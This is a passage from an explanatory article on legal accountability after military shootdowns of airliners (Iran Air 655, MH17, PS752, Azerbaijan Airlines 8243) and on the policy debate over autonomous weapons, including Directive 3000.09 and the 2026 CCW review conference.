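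Iran had taken its own case to the International Court of Justice on 17 May 1989. Iran and the United States settled before the judges heard arguments, and the International Court of Justice (1996) removed the case from its list on 22 February 1996. In the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States repeated its "deep regret", accepted no liability and agreed to pay $131.8 million.

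Of the $131.8 million settlement, $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The often quoted figure of $213,000 comes from dividing the same money among all 290 dead. The remaining $70 million settled other disputes, including one over bank accounts, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996), but many retellings treat the whole sum as compensation for the airliner. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016) says that the annexes naming the heirs and explaining how they would be paid apparently never became public.

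### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

In November 2022, a Dutch court convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko of murder, sentenced them to life in prison and ordered them to pay the relatives more than €16 million. The three had held senior positions among the separatists and had helped to obtain and move the Buk launcher. The court acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov. All four were tried in their absence, and none of the three convicted men has served the sentence.

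The crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, as the crew of the Vincennes had, but that did not help the defendants. Soldiers of a state at war have a legal right to take part in the fighting, but Russia and the defendants denied that the defendants belonged to Russia's armed forces, so the defendants had no right to shoot at any aircraft. Largely because of who the shooters were, this shooting was murder, while immunity blocked a lawsuit over the one by the Vincennes.

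Two international bodies then ruled against Russia itself. In May 2025 ICAO's council found that Russia had broken the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In July the European Court of Human Rights held it responsible for the deaths. Neither body had to identify the person who fired. Russia rejected both rulings and appealed against the first to the International Court of Justice.

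### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Iran's admission left most of the dispute unresolved. In April 2023 an Iranian military court convicted several lower-ranking personnel. The families and the governments of Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom rejected the trial as a sham that spared senior officials. Iran had set aside $150,000 for each victim's family, but the four governments wanted a full account and an apology as well as compensation.

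In Canada, several families who sued Iran needed an exception to the immunity of foreign states for deaths abroad, and Canadian law had one for terrorism. This gave them a strong reason to argue that the attack was intentional, even though a reckless mistake was at least as plausible. Iran did not take part, so nobody argued the other side, and in May 2021 the judge accepted that the attack was intentional. A month later, the Canadian government's forensic team reported that it had found no evidence of a planned attack. In January 2022, the court awarded the families C$107 million plus interest and costs.

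The four governments have brought two cases:

| Forum | Filed | Claim | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | July 2023 | Iran failed to prevent, investigate and prosecute an attack on civil aviation | Iran objected to the court's jurisdiction in January 2025, and the four governments replied that May |
| ICAO's council | January 2024 | Iran used weapons against a civil aircraft | The council accepted jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice |

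Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026) reports that the four governments filed their answer to Iran's appeal on 27 March 2026. More than six years after the shootdown, both proceedings were still about jurisdiction over Iran.

### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

Four days after the crash, Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, demanded that Russia apologize, admit guilt, punish those responsible and pay compensation (Fortune, 2024). President Vladimir Putin had already apologized for a "tragic incident" without saying that Russia had caused it. By July 2025, Azerbaijan's prosecutors had learned only that the Russian investigation was continuing, and Aliyev was planning to go to international courts, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Baku to seek international arbitration against Moscow over fatal plane crash* (2025).

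Putin acknowledged the missiles that October and promised compensation. JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* reports that a Russian insurer had by then paid the airline 1.003 billion roubles, about $12 million, and that survivors and relatives had received 358.4 million roubles. Azerbaijan objected that these were insurance payments, not compensation from the Russian state.

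In December 2025 the head of Russia's Investigative Committee told Azerbaijan that he had closed the criminal case, Azerbaijan's foreign minister said, according to APA's *Head of Russia’s Investigative Committee sends letter to Azerbaijan* (2025). Azernews describes a leaked letter that attributed the crash to bad weather. Nobody has explained how it leaked. If the letter is genuine, the committee contradicted both Putin and the accident investigation, in which Russian specialists had taken part. That investigation concluded that a missile had hit the aircraft, according to JAMnews' *Russia drops probe into Azerbaijani plane downed by its air defences*.

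The two foreign ministries announced a settlement on 15 April 2026. The *Joint Statement* (2026), published by Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, attributed the crash to "the unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace. It named no unit or person and gave no amount. Azerbaijan had in effect dropped its demand for punishment, and in July its foreign minister said direct flights to Russia would soon resume, as The Moscow Times' *Azerbaijan and Russia to Restore Direct Flights Halted After Deadly Plane Crash* (2026) reports.

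### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons will create deaths for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose that an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who are surrendering. The argument then runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for a death only if they could have foreseen or controlled what caused it.
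2. The programmers could not foresee this attack, because the weapon learned its behavior from examples and met a situation they had never tested.
3. The commander could not foresee it either, and did not choose the target.
4. Punishing a machine is meaningless.
5. So nobody is to blame, and it is wrong to fight with weapons that make this possible.

The usual reply targets the third step. A commander does not need to foresee a particular error, only the risk of one. If a weapon picks the wrong target in 1 percent of attacks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack in *n* is

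$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

If each attack has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 63 percent after 100 attacks and 95 percent after 300. A commander who knows the error rate and uses the weapon among civilians anyway may be reckless, and Human Rights Watch notes that serious violations committed recklessly can be war crimes. Under the law of armed conflict, the state is also responsible for what its forces do, and it owes compensation for violations even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

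The reply works well when somebody knew the risk or should have measured it, but less well when a weapon passes reasonable tests and then fails in a way nobody expected. The state can still pay compensation, but Sparrow wanted a person who could justly be held to account. Human error also leaves this kind of gap. Before any court ruled on the 290 deaths caused by the Vincennes, Fogarty had found no negligence on the ship, so in the Navy's view nobody deserved punishment.

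No weapon chose its own target in any of the four airliner cases, so they cannot disprove the argument. They do show that a human decision to fire does not guarantee accountability. The person who turned the firing key on the Vincennes was known, but the families still lost in court because of immunity. Russia could presumably identify the crew that fired on Flight 8243, but it closed the case. In the Flight 17 case, by contrast, judges convicted men who had helped to supply the weapon, even though the court had not established who launched the missile. Courts could similarly convict people who deploy an autonomous weapon, if they had jurisdiction over them.

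Autonomy would not have changed the result in *Koohi*, because the judges wrote that the government's immunity applies whether its missiles "turn out to be 'smart' or dumb". In other cases, autonomy could make it easier to evade responsibility. Russia and Azerbaijan described a missile attack as the unintended operation of a system, even though the system was a Pantsir, which has a crew. Outsiders without the logs would find such an explanation harder to challenge if the weapon were autonomous. Good logs could also help investigators, because a complete record of what the software detected and why it fired would be more reliable than a frightened crew's memories.

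If compensation did not require proof of fault, families would not have to obtain secret code or show whose mistake it was. The 1996 settlement worked roughly this way for the Iranian families, nearly eight years after the deaths. But a government can pay this way without disclosing what went wrong, and other crews may go on using the same equipment.

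## How the incidents are used in the debate on autonomous weapons

Governments, campaigners and military writers use these incidents to argue about which weapons should exist. Supporters of a ban or strict limits cite Petrov's judgment in 1983, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the reported Kargu-2 attack in Libya. Those who would permit autonomous weapons with safeguards cite the crew of the Vincennes, who misread correct data, and automatic defenses that have protected ships and cities. Most of these cases can support either side.

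### Petrov and the cost of waiting

Petrov's decision shows that a person can doubt a machine for reasons nobody programmed into it, such as the small number of missiles. It is weaker evidence that people are generally better than machines at recognizing false warnings, because a program that required confirmation from a second kind of sensor would also have rejected this one.

How far the case applies to other weapons depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *F* be the harm from attacking something harmless, *M* the harm from failing to stop a real attack, and *p* the probability that the attack is real. Firing does less expected harm than waiting only if

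$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions, while waiting for confirmation does far less harm if the country can still retaliate afterward. If launching on a false alarm would be 99 times as harmful as failing to launch during a real attack, a launch is justified only when the probability that the attack is real exceeds 99 percent. For a ship's gun firing at a missile-like object over empty sea, failing to fire at a real missile might be 99 times as harmful as firing at a false alarm, so a probability just above 1 percent would be enough. A person can therefore consistently cite Petrov in favor of human control over nuclear weapons and support automatic missile defenses.

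Supporters of automatic defense can cite the frigate Stark, whose Phalanx gun was on standby in 1987 when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. In January 2024 the destroyer Gravely used Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile away. But a weapon that is reliable against missiles may not be reliable against people, because it is harder to tell civilians from fighters, who often look and move alike, than to tell civilian objects from incoming missiles.

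The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict others, so it is not asking navies to stop using their missile defenses. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users will probably not know who or what such weapons will strike, or when and where. This objection applies much more strongly to a drone searching a town than to a gun covering the water around one ship.

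### Human error as an argument for both sides

The Vincennes incident shows that people under stress can ignore good data, but it does not show that a machine would have held fire. Captain Rogers waited even after the aircraft came within the announced limit of 20 miles, and a machine programmed to fire at that distance would have fired sooner. A machine programmed not to fire on climbing aircraft would not have shot down the airliner, but it might also have failed to fire on a real attacker.

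Hawley uses the Patriot shootdowns to argue that human supervision is itself unreliable. For about 20 years, Patriot and similar systems had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. Officials could claim to meet the requirement by having "a warm body" at the console. After the loss of the F/A-18, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer directing the battle, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the officer had done what the Army trained its crews to do.

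Hawley considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, because a human supervisor may be a poor safeguard, and a treaty that required "meaningful human control" would have the same weakness unless it specified how much time and information the person must have.

Some soldiers argue for human control by citing their own mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos, then leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, authorized an attack that wounded two Rangers. He thinks software might have detected contradictions in the reports, but that a person should still make the decision to attack in close ground combat, where that decision depends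 on judging intentions.

The incident only weakly supports this conclusion, because an experienced person with several sources of information made the mistake. It is better evidence for accountability, since Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision was his. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, because he considers the sky orderly and identification there straightforward. But air defense crews and computers have repeatedly misidentified airliners and friendly jets.

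### Libya and the threshold

Campaigners have cited Libya as the first time weapons chose human targets, but the UN report does not establish that this happened. The 2026 claims from Ukraine are stronger evidence. The date of the first autonomous attack also depends on how "autonomous" is defined. According to Just Security, the Harpy, an older weapon that homes in on radars, is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

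Supporters of faster development also benefit from the claim that others already use fully autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that Russia is already fielding such systems and learning from every attack, and concludes that the United States must start experimenting now. Yet the paper also says that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, which weakens its argument for urgency.

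### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties:

- **Complex interactions.** Parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not expect.
- **Tight coupling.** One event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for anyone to understand the problem and intervene.

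The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. NORAD's 427M warning system had 84 computers, which could form 3,486 pairs, and some failures involve three or more parts, so testers cannot try every combination. Such accidents are called "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are frequent.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear weapons and found many close calls. He also argued that safety measures can cause accidents by adding parts and interactions. Two of the incidents fit this argument well. In 1980 a message meant to test NORAD's communication lines became a false warning of attack, and in 2003 Patriot's standby rule, intended as an extra human check, turned an order to prepare into a launch.

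Other cases fit the theory less well. The clock error at Dhahran was a known fault that came from a simple calculation, and the gun at Lohatla had a broken part. Even the Patriot shootdowns were not a complete surprise. A member of the Army's investigating team told Hawley that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. The theory explains why no one can remove every fault, but commanders could have prevented some of these deaths by acting on what their organizations already knew.

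Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the first American policy on autonomous weapons, applied the theory to such weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) and *Army of None* (2018). He argued that a person who makes a mistake may notice and stop, while a faulty autonomous weapon can keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition or someone regains control. A whole fleet of weapons running identical software can also make the same error.

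Suppose 1,000 drones each meet a civilian truck that looks like a military one. If each drone has an independent 1 percent chance of attacking, about 10 trucks will be hit, and the chance of more than 30 is less than one in a million. If all the drones share the same software, there may instead be a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 attack, though the average is still 10. People can share errors too, as Patriot crews did after the same poor training, but they rarely all fail in the same way at once. Restricting the drones' number, range and flight time would limit the damage from a shared fault.

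The main reply comes from research on high-reliability organizations. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that had very few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, backup, open reporting of mistakes and the authority of junior staff to stop an operation. The US Navy's submarine safety program is another example. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, started the program after the last loss, and has since lost no submarine certified under it.

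These records show that complex systems can be much safer than Perrow's theory might suggest, but similar safety is harder to achieve with autonomous weapons. Carrier crews practice the same work every day and can stop when something looks wrong. An autonomous weapon may not face a real enemy until war, and that enemy will try to deceive it. Full autonomy also removes the people who, in these organizations, notice trouble.

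A weapon that makes no errors in *n* independent test trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For example, a thousand trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of 0.3 percent. This limit applies only to the conditions tested.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. It is meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), include attacks on people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The directive lists jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations among the causes of such failures.

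Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the requirements of the current version:

- The Pentagon must test a weapon under realistic conditions, and test it again if machine learning or another change alters how it operates.
- The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop the attack or ask an operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand its displays readily.
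- For weapons that need special review, senior officials must approve both development and fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for an urgent military need.

The 2012 directive's rules on displays and training address problems seen on the Vincennes and in Patriot units. Scharre later discussed the Patriot shootdowns at length, so they may well have influenced the directive. But the evidence for this is circumstantial, and the directive presents its rules as general safeguards.

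The link is weaker still for the 2023 revision. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) gives the official reasons as new technology, changes within the department and a different security environment. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits.

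In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The reason was again the progress of AI, not an incident. The update was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December. By law, the Pentagon must explain any change to Congress within 30 days.

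CSIS wants the updated directive to cover software that selects targets and directs forces, as well as weapons, which could bring a system like Maven under it. CSIS bases its case mainly on the war in Ukraine and competition with Russia, although covering a system like Maven would be an obvious argument for the change after the strike on the Minab school.

Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense officials that putting AI adoption ahead of governance may have led to faulty military operations, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defense bill, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

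The Pentagon has meanwhile expanded its use of autonomy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In October a congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI projects did not always closely follow its guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

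Rules that clearly resulted from an incident tend to be much narrower. Examples are the Air Force's limits on Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns and Strategic Air Command's sensor check after the false alarms of 1980. In both cases, the organization that had seen the failure could also order the change in procedure.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Commentators often cite Petrov to support such commitments, but the statement did not mention any incident, and there is no public evidence that his case led to it.

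The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also would not have prevented the Cold War false alarms, because people already controlled the decision to launch, and a leader with that control can still act on a false warning.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block them. In December 2021, about six months after the Libya story spread worldwide, the members agreed only to continue talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). The story publicized the campaign for a treaty but did not overcome opposition to one.

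The next chance came at the review conference in Geneva in November 2026. An expert group had drafted a set of possible elements for new rules. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) said in August that these captured much of the common ground. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account of the conference, says that the group adopted a heavily weakened report in September. He describes how the proposed mandate then changed in the last days of the conference:

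| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" a "protocol", with weaker alternatives to both terms |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", partly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday morning | Negotiate an "instrument" that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

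The members accepted the last version. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that members will decide only afterward whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

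The dispute was mainly about law. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary rules. Most participating governments thought the existing laws were not designed for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one. Campaigners argued that delay was dangerous because these weapons were being used in current wars, but neither account of the conference connects the outcome to a particular incident.

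An incident can lead to a treaty rule when the facts are clear enough and governments agree on the remedy. In 1984, the year after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, ICAO's members adopted an amendment to the Chicago Convention that prohibits using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. No automated weapon was involved, and the rule did not require governments to give up a weapon they wanted.

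Løvold thinks supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons should now pursue them outside the CCW. They could then adopt a treaty without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind countries that refused to join. The 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines was negotiated outside the CCW too, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.
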